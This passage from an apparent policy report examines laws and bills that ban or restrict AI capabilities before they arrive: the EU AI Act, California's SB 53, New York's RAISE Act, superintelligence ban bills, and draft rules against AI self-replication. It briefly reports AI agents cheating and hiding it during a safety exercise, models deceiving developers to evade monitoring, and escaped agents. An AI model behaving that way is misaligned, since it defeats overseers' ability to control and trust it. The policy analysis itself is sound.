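A commercial explanation fits most of these changes better. Anthropic says it could meet the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost but might not be able to do the same for higher levels. The company has also tightened its policy, for example by giving its independent trust the power to demand outside reviews. But most of the additions concern disclosure, which costs the company much less than a pause.

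Autonomous replication looks like an exception. The capability has almost no buyers, so a rule against it should have been easy to keep, yet all three companies weakened theirs within about six months. They may have been acting on what they had learned, since the early tests were crude and no model was close to passing the whole sequence. But the rules concerned the *ability* to replicate, which consists largely of skills that customers pay for. A company that kept improving its agents would eventually have crossed the threshold even if no agent ever made an unapproved copy, a problem that a rule against the act itself would have avoided.

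Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 fits what Williams and Freund said about incentives. The company announced that it had met a threshold when meeting it no longer required a pause, and it based the announcement on a forecast it could have kept private. But a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose such things to investors, so we cannot attribute the announcement to the new policy alone.

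Commercial motives explain the six-week delay less well, because nothing obliged Anthropic to accept it. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research, and that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later it delayed a model on its own. Two other decisions were also costly: refusing the Pentagon's terms and, in April 2026, offering its Mythos model to only about forty companies because it could help hackers.

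Even so, restraint can benefit a company commercially. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, since rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had also been circulating that weekend, but it suggests that investors weren't alarmed. Amodei argues that safety practices attract staff, and he asks those who join to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. The more such practices help the company, the harder it is to tell whether it adopts them on principle or for commercial reasons. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

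Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations lead to different predictions. Internal records could show whether engineers had judged a safeguard impossible before managers knew that a model would soon need it. Anthropic also promises in its policy to take stricter measures if it can be confident that its rivals are taking them too. If rivals adopt them and Anthropic does not, its argument about rivals was an excuse. The postponed training run may provide a test sooner. If the security work is unfinished in January and OpenAI has just released a better model, extending the delay would be expensive, and no rule would require it.

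## Prohibitions in AI law and in the bills of 2026

Unlike a safety policy, which a company can rewrite at any time, a statute binds the company until legislators change it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, which hardly anyone in Europe defended, and live biometric identification in public places, which police wanted. The two bans can be compared unusually closely because the same institutions negotiated them at the same time, and both were largely imposed before the practices were in use.

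### Social scoring and live facial recognition in the EU

A social score rates people on their behaviour or character and leads to worse treatment for those who score badly. Live biometric identification mostly means live facial recognition, which European police had tried but seldom adopted. Germany's federal police tested it at a Berlin railway station in 2017 and 2018, and Nice tested it at its carnival in 2019. In January 2020 a leaked paper from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, suggested banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years. The version published a month later omitted the idea.

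| Stage | Social scoring | Live biometric identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Banned for public authorities | Banned, except to find victims, prevent attacks or pursue suspects in serious crimes |
| National governments' position, December 2022 | Ban extended to companies | Exceptions widened, for example to threats to critical infrastructure |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned for everyone | Banned without exceptions |
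| Final act, 2024 | Banned for everyone | Banned, with exceptions that need approval |

The ban on social scoring became broader during drafting, and nobody organised to stop it. On facial recognition, the Parliament wanted a complete ban, while the national governments, which run the police, wanted exceptions. The final text is much closer to the governments' position. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 16 listed kinds of serious crime. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in emergencies, when police may start first and apply within 24 hours. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

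Legislators might have written the same exceptions without any pressure from police, because a live search for a kidnapped child has an obvious benefit, while most Europeans see no benefit in social scoring.

The ban on social scoring is also narrower than it sounds. It covers a score only if the resulting treatment is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or unrelated to the setting in which the data was collected. A bank may still refuse a loan because of an applicant's debts. The definition therefore kept most kinds of scoring that already had paying users legal, without a list of exceptions.

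The bans took effect in February 2025. Since that August, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator is known to have fined anyone under Article 5. That may be because companies are obeying, but many countries were also late to appoint an authority to enforce the act.

Hungary came closest to a public test of Article 5 of the EU AI Act. In March 2025 it banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5, because attending a march is far less serious than the crimes for which the article allows exceptions. But Hungarian police send still images to a central institute for matching, and the EU ban covers only "real-time" identification, so the dispute was partly about how soon after a photograph is taken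 a search must happen to count as real-time. Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June anyway. Police said afterwards that they would not pursue the participants, and no court ruled on the article's wording.

Later amendments have not changed either ban. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2026 negotiators agreed on a delay and on an addition to Article 5, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. This ban came late, when such tools already had many users, and xAI's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal in January by producing the images in large numbers. The users were unlikely to defend the tools in public, which may be why negotiators agreed to the ban so quickly.

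Article 5 does not forbid autonomous replication, weight exfiltration or automated AI research. The act addresses such risks by requiring developers of the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, to assess serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. It calls for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

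It is uncertain whether such reports would arrive. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU duty has important limits, and that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of the act's purpose. It cites two other incidents from May and June 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

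### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mostly a disclosure law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and how they handle the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

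The law requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of an incident is narrow:

| Event | When a developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | If this results in death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | If this causes death or bodily injury |
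| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | If this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | If harm results |

If a thief copied the weights of the world's best model, the developer would therefore have no duty to report it under the law's provision on weights until somebody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could count only as deception. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating, but they were in a safety exercise at the time. Lawyers could argue about whether that exercise was designed to provoke deception.

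SB 53 makes a company's promises partly enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Those terms would allow Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was much closer to an advance prohibition. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the danger of their uses.

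New York removed a similar clause from its RAISE Act after the legislature passed the bill. The June 2025 version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after its sponsors agreed to amend it, and the legislature passed the amendments in 2026.

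| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No longer forbidden |
| Theft or "escape" of weights | Reportable if it showed a higher risk of critical harm | Reportable on California's terms, if someone is hurt |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

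The amended act takes most of its text from SB 53 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027.

In both California and New York, developers avoided a rule that might have stopped them from releasing a product and accepted one that required them to describe it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and the law required little that the company was not already publishing. The burden a rule placed on developers seems to have mattered more than whether the dangerous capability had arrived, since no released model had caused anything close to 100 deaths when New York dropped its clause restricting release.

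States may be moving back towards stricter rules. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that lost in the Texas cities of Denton and Austin won in the state legislature. AI companies and their allies have tried to get Congress to override state laws in the same way, so far with less success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then looked for a way to attach an override to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December.

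President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of some broadband money. Because an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, the White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026 for a national law that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI.

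Congress is not known to have banned any AI technology before it was used. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

A federal law that overrode the states' rules might at first have few workable requirements of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework and found that its main requirements relied on methods nobody has developed, including ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control. If Congress adopted such a framework and overrode the states' rules immediately, developers could spend years under neither set of rules.

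The Senate vote was lopsided partly because many Republican states have AI laws of their own, on subjects like child safety and faked images of politicians, and their governors did not want to lose them. An override aimed only at rules for frontier models would threaten fewer states. California and New York, which have the best-known rules of that kind, have few allies in a Republican Congress, much as Austin had few in the Texas legislature.

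### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed much stronger rules on 23 September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and a list of forbidden traits.

The permanent ban covers building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first definition covers systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. The second covers systems that could plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then carry out the plan. An earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), included systems that "match" people across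 a broad range of tasks. AI already equals skilled people at many tasks, so the earlier wording might have applied years sooner.

The pause would begin immediately for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Like the 2019 Massachusetts bill on facial recognition, this moratorium would stay in force if officials did nothing. An administration that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty.

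The bill's list of forbidden traits goes further than either. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- hack into computers
- deceive people
- modify the system's own functions

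Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

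Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." But Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. If both chambers don't pass it before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

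### Three other proposals

Five days later, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The bill also includes independent auditors inside every frontier developer and criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Khanna consulted nonprofits including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

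In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban AI systems that can seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It sets no threshold of size or intelligence. It would also restrict the precursors of such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

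More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

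On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a legislative proposal by Hamza Chaudhry. The proposal would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed systems that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright.

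| Proposal | Sponsor | Main prohibition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, six precursor traits and, temporarily, work on advanced AI | Introduced in September, no vote known |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | Self-improving models, until an agency approves them | Announced in September, introduction not confirmed |
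| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Sobel | AI that could overpower the authorities | Introduced in September, second reading set for 13 November, not known to have advanced |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Future of Life Institute | The most dangerous systems, with testing for others | Published as a proposal, no sponsor in Congress known |

### The objection that today's AI is already covered

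Del Schlangen, writing in Reason on 19 November, argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw models that companies and their customers use every day. He cites the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. People might disagree about whether METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but Schlangen notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

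The text strongly supports the objection. A model that writes most of a developer's code is automating part of AI research, in the ordinary sense of "automating". The rule against possession could also apply to people who never trained a model, such as a university group that has downloaded an open-weight model good at finding security flaws.

In defense of the bill, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He also argued that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold developers to their word, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. On this view, the bill is needed because current models have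 the traits it describes.

That position is coherent, but the sponsors would be taking away something that companies use, and the bill only partly addresses this. According to the September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. Removing the capability for automated research would be hard because it relies on much the same coding agents that other businesses use. If the agency could not separate the two uses, customers might lose a product they depend on.

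In November Casar began promoting a smaller alternative. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject might win Republican votes in the new Congress. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. Schlangen's objection would also apply to a shorter bill with the same definition.

### Which parts are still advance prohibitions

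A single bill can contain both kinds of rule. The ban on superintelligence is an advance prohibition, because nobody has a system that beats people at most tasks, so nobody would have to give one up. Sobel's definition probably also describes only systems that nobody has, although a model that could disable government computer networks might come close to meeting it.

The rules on precursor traits would be ordinary bans, at least for hacking and automating research, and so would the pause. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice the bill's computing threshold, so developers have been building and selling such systems for more than three years. Khanna's ban would be an advance ban only if the final text did not cover the supervised AI research that developers already do.

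If demand drives opposition, most objections should be about the pause and the traits, and most of the public ones are. Schlangen's main complaint is about the traits. Casar said that some people in the technology industry had objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. They worry that Chinese developers would carry on.

But the ban on superintelligence also has opponents, unlike the ban on social scoring. Investors have put enormous sums into companies that openly aim to build superintelligence, and Meta named a research division after it in 2025. Unlike the future winners in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the companies that hope to gain know who they are, and they are already organised. Trump sees a national interest as well, and in September he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A technology can evidently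 gain defenders before it exists if enough people have a stake in its success.

Industry opinion is divided, though. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to regulation put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On the day the sponsors unveiled their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Wanting some limits does not imply support for this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

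Demand alone does not easily explain Britain's position. Sobel's central ban would stop nobody from using anything that exists today, yet the government opposed it. Google DeepMind is based in London and ministers want AI companies to invest, so ministers may have worried more about the signal a ban would send than about the rule itself. They may also have doubted that a ban in one medium-sized country would achieve much. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

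Party politics also matters, since a bill from Sanders would have struggled in a Republican Congress whatever its subject. None of the four proposals is known to have faced a vote on its substance, so legislators have not had to choose between the superintelligence ban and the parts that would affect current products.

### Election money and opinion polls

The industry began spending on elections before the ban bills appeared, largely to oppose much milder state laws. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports a single national standard for AI. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress and had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Meta put $65 million into its own funds for state elections. On the other side,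 Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The early figures above suggest a spending imbalance of about nine to one, close to the ratio in Denton's fracking referendum, though they leave out spending later in the campaign. The money did not secure a federal override in 2025. It may have influenced legislators who never became targets, but that is hard to measure because politicians who drop a bill seldom say that a campaign fund was the reason.

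Polls, however, have found majority support for restricting AI. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a British poll by YouGov for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent supported outlawing AI smarter than people.

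Groups that want a ban commissioned two of these polls, and mentioning proof of safety in a question encourages agreement. Respondents also had nothing to give up, because none of them had used a superhuman AI. Their support may fall if they learn that a rule would remove a tool they use at work, just as support fell in the price-cap experiment when participants experienced shortages. Gallup's question did mention a drawback, slower progress, but it is a vague one.

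People may feel more strongly about parts of the industry they can see. Cappelletti cites a 2026 poll in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Data centres are a visible source of that concern. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building them, partly to allow time for federal rules (Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Axios reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, are united in opposing data centres. A bill to restrict frontier AI might gain more from that alliance than from the polls on superintelligence, because opponents of a data centre live near one another and attend the same council meetings.

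### International proposals

Scientists proposed worldwide versions of some of these prohibitions before any legislature took them up. In March 2024 a group including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and leading Chinese researchers met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This wording forbids the *ability*, as the companies' abandoned thresholds did. Because it requires human assistance as well as approval, it might also forbid an agent that can start further agents unaided, even if a customer has authorised it to do so.

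A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, followed in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The call gave autonomous replication as a possible example but left governments to choose the limits. That made it easier to sign, but postponed the argument about definitions that later caused trouble for Casar and Sanders. Less than a month before the deadline, no such binding agreement was known to exist.

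In Britain, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government in January 2026 whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard (2026)). The same group drafted Sobel's bill and published the letter to Burnham. A small campaign can evidently do much of the work behind an advance ban when no industry or profession has a direct interest in passing it.

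In late September 2026, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded that governments and others must press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. A joint statement like this can help start negotiations, but it does not bind developers or the governments that sign it.

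Burnham proposed a more formal process on 30 November. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Most of this is closer to the disclosure laws of California and New York than to the bill Burnham's government had rejected. Burnham also said that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle that could support a ban on autonomous replication if governments spelled out what it forbids.

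Any such compact would need agreement from governments that disagree about whether to restrict AI at all. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States and Russia, which had resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same month. In September Trump had told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

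## How to write an advance rule that lasts

Good drafting can help an advance rule survive the arrival of the technology it forbids, but it cannot create political support. Past cases offer only one or two examples of most design choices. Each choice also has a drawback, often that it makes the rule harder to pass.

### What to forbid and what to allow

A drafter can forbid an outcome, such as tracking strangers through a city, or a trait of the technology, such as comparing faces. A trait is easier to check for, but people may reach the same outcome without it. Some American police forces now use Track, a tool from the company Veritone that follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. It uses no biometric data, so it escapes most facial recognition laws, according to The Marshall Project (2025). In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Veritone's chief executive,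 Ryan Steelberg, said the company had asked how it could help police "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The 1899 ban on gas shells and the first cloning laws also left people other ways to reach the same outcome.

Defining the outcome closes that gap, but the definition can easily be too broad. A ban on identifying people in public would stop a detective from recognising a suspect on video. It may also be impossible to tell whether someone has broken an outcome rule until the harm is done. One compromise is to forbid the outcome, list the known methods as examples and let an agency update the list, much as California's health department can update the state's description of cloning.

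A ban needs to protect useful related activities from the start, or the people who rely on them will join the opposition. San Francisco made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Because the ban included the words "obtain" and "retain", it also covered employees' iPhones.

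The broad wording also helped in other cases. The phrase about information covered searches that officers asked other agencies to run. "Obtain" would also cover a swap like the one Milwaukee police considered in 2025, of 2.5 million photographs for $24,000 worth of search licences. A ban on *buying* the software might not have covered that.

It therefore seems better to keep the broad verbs and write in exceptions. The blinding laser protocol did something similar by letting armies keep their rangefinders and dazzlers. But users will press for wider exceptions, and a broad rule can be hard to obey. In The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts feared that police would ignore ordinances that also restricted information from outside agencies, partly because departments struggle to trace where their tips come from.

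### Review dates, regulators and tests

An end date is meant to prevent a rule from outliving its purpose. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson gives examples from the early days of lifts. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that went faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed attendants in cities of more than 50,000 people. He argues that such statutes soon become outdated and are difficult to repeal.

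The default if legislators do nothing by a ban's end date matters more than the date itself. California replaced its first cloning ban in time because the law required a report before the end date, while its ban on facial recognition in body cameras lapsed. A law that requires a review and keeps the ban in force unless legislators vote to end it avoids an accidental lapse. The drawbacks are that an obsolete ban may also continue and that organised opponents know when to prepare their campaign. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted since 1990 without a fixed review date.

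A regulator that already has staff can decide the first difficult case quickly. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a committee reviewing gene-splicing proposals by the time Biogen wanted to move there, so the city could extend an existing system to companies. By contrast, many EU countries were late to appoint anyone to enforce the AI Act. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes the agency proposed in the Sanders-Casar bill, which would monitor frontier AI systems throughout their development and use, advised by a board of independent experts.

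Such an agency costs money before it has much to do. It may also have to learn the technology from the companies it regulates, which Dickinson considers a common route to regulatory capture. Stationing government inspectors inside AI companies would make the agency less dependent on what the companies choose to tell it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests such inspectors, following the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, along with outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

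The regulator also needs a test that gives a clear answer, because an ambiguous one leaves the decision to whoever has the most to gain. The 14-day limit on embryo research is clear because anyone can count the days. Anthropic, by contrast, could not determine whether its models had crossed some capability thresholds. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that AI benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes clear limits hard to set.

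Clear numerical thresholds go out of date. The Sanders-Casar pause applies from 10^25 computing operations, but Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model with about 4 × 10^23 operations at the slow rate (10^25 ÷ 3^3), or about 5 × 10^19 at the fast rate. Somebody must therefore have the power to lower the threshold, and each reduction would bring more developers under the rule.

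A vaguer standard such as "reasonable care" ages better, but it is harder to apply. Montana tried one for driving speeds from 1995 to 1998. Dickinson, who generally favours standards for new technology, concedes that most drivers prefer a posted limit.

### Rivals, higher governments and defenders

A rule that binds only one competitor gives that competitor a good argument for abandoning it. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. The argument no longer applies if the rule also binds rivals and each can check that the others are complying. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other.

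The least willing government can delay a rule that needs every government's agreement, as the talks on autonomous weapons have shown. A country could instead pass a rule that takes effect once named rivals adopt it. That is easier to accept, but a rival could keep the rule from ever taking effect by not adopting it.

Passing a rule at a higher level of government protects it from the kind of override that ended Denton's fracking ban. Police would also find it harder to evade the ban by asking another force to run the search, and Crockford thought a federal restriction would work best. But national legislatures are harder to persuade, and a single repeal there ends the rule everywhere. Voters can give a city rule some protection by passing it themselves. In Portland, Maine, city rules kept the council from changing the voters' facial recognition ban for five years, though they would not have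 stopped the state from overriding it.

A rule lasts longer if somebody would lose money or status without it, as Coate and Morris's model of adaptation predicts. San Francisco's surveillance law gives advocates a modest stake by paying their legal fees when they win. An AI rule requiring outside testing would give the testing firms a reason to defend it.

A group with a stake in a rule might defend it long after it has stopped being useful. By 1902 the lift operators' union in St Paul, Minnesota, represented 90 per cent of the city's operators, according to a newspaper Dickinson cites, and wanted to bar anyone without a licence from the job. A drafter who gives a group such a stake should therefore assign review of the rule to someone else.

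### Drafting a ban on self-copying

Since almost nobody wants to buy autonomous replication, the main difficulty in banning it is to avoid banning products that resemble it.

One such product is Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic's documentation describes "agent teams", in which one running copy of Claude assigns tasks to others and combines their results. Teams stay off until the user changes a setting. In another mode, Claude can start helpers that inherit the whole conversation so far, without anyone approving each one.

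A first draft might follow the red line that scientists agreed in Beijing in 2024:

> Draft 1. No AI system may be able to copy itself without human approval and assistance.

Draft 1 would make Claude Code illegal, because it can start helpers without human assistance. The original wording, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the product would still be illegal if the helpers used a different model. Draft 1 also doesn't say which person or company must obey it, and a court cannot fine a model.

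The helpers do not copy the file of model weights. They are new sessions that use weights already on the company's servers, which suggests a narrower rule:

> Draft 2. No company may let an AI system copy its own weights to another computer unless a person approves the copy.

The rule now allows Claude Code, but it would stop an AI system that manages a data centre from putting a model on more servers when demand rose, unless a person approved each time. It also leaves a loophole for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, which could download a fresh copy from a public website and arguably not have copied its own weights. Nor would the rule cover the cryptocurrency projects that copied only an agent's program and instructions.

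The danger is agents that nobody authorised or can stop, whichever file they came from. The World Economic Forum (2025) comes closer to addressing this when it lists "unauthorized self-replication" among behaviours to forbid, which covers the act but not the ability to perform it.

> Draft 3. Nobody may operate an AI system that starts other AI agents unless a person has approved this and can stop them.

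This permits both the programming tool and the data centre. However, an owner could approve unlimited offspring for ever, and approval would become a formality. The last draft therefore limits what a person can approve:

> **Draft 4** (a) Nobody may operate an AI system that starts an agent, or keeps one running, outside an authorisation that a named person gave in advance. (b) The authorisation must limit the number of agents, the computers and accounts they may use, and how long they may run. An authorisation that an AI system grants or extends is void. (c) The operator must be able to stop every agent. (d) "Agent" includes a copy of the same model, a different model, and a program that uses a model running elsewhere. (e) Before releasing a model, its developer must test whether it stays within such limits. Operators and developers must report any breach to the regulator within 72 hours,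 whether or not anyone is hurt.

| Situation | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer's agent starts five helpers for one task | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal within set limits |
| An AI system puts a model on more servers as demand rises | Illegal | Illegal without approval each time | Legal | Legal within set limits |
| An agent installs a fresh download of its own model on a server nobody authorised | Illegal | Arguably legal | Illegal | Illegal |
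| An owner lets agents multiply indefinitely but can stop them | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

Under Draft 4, a programmer could authorise ten agents on the company's own cloud account until Friday. If one of them rented a server elsewhere or started an eleventh agent, the operator would be in breach. Both limits are easy to check from account records, without measuring how capable the model is.

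The draft would still put some burden on ordinary products. Anthropic's documentation lists known limitations in how agent teams shut down, so even this product might need work to meet clause (c). A regulator would also have to set maximums for the number of agents and the duration, because someone could otherwise authorise 10,000 agents for ten years. The draft doesn't cover copying weights without running them, which needs a separate security rule.

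The ban works by making operators careful. It cannot make an escaped agent obey, however it is worded. Clause (e) matters most because it applies before anything has gone wrong.

### Keeping the option of restraint open

Advice on drafting advance rules assumes that acting early is sensible, which many people dispute. Barnett argues for acting early even without certainty that advanced AI is dangerous, because governments may later decide that it is, and by then they may be unable to do anything about it.

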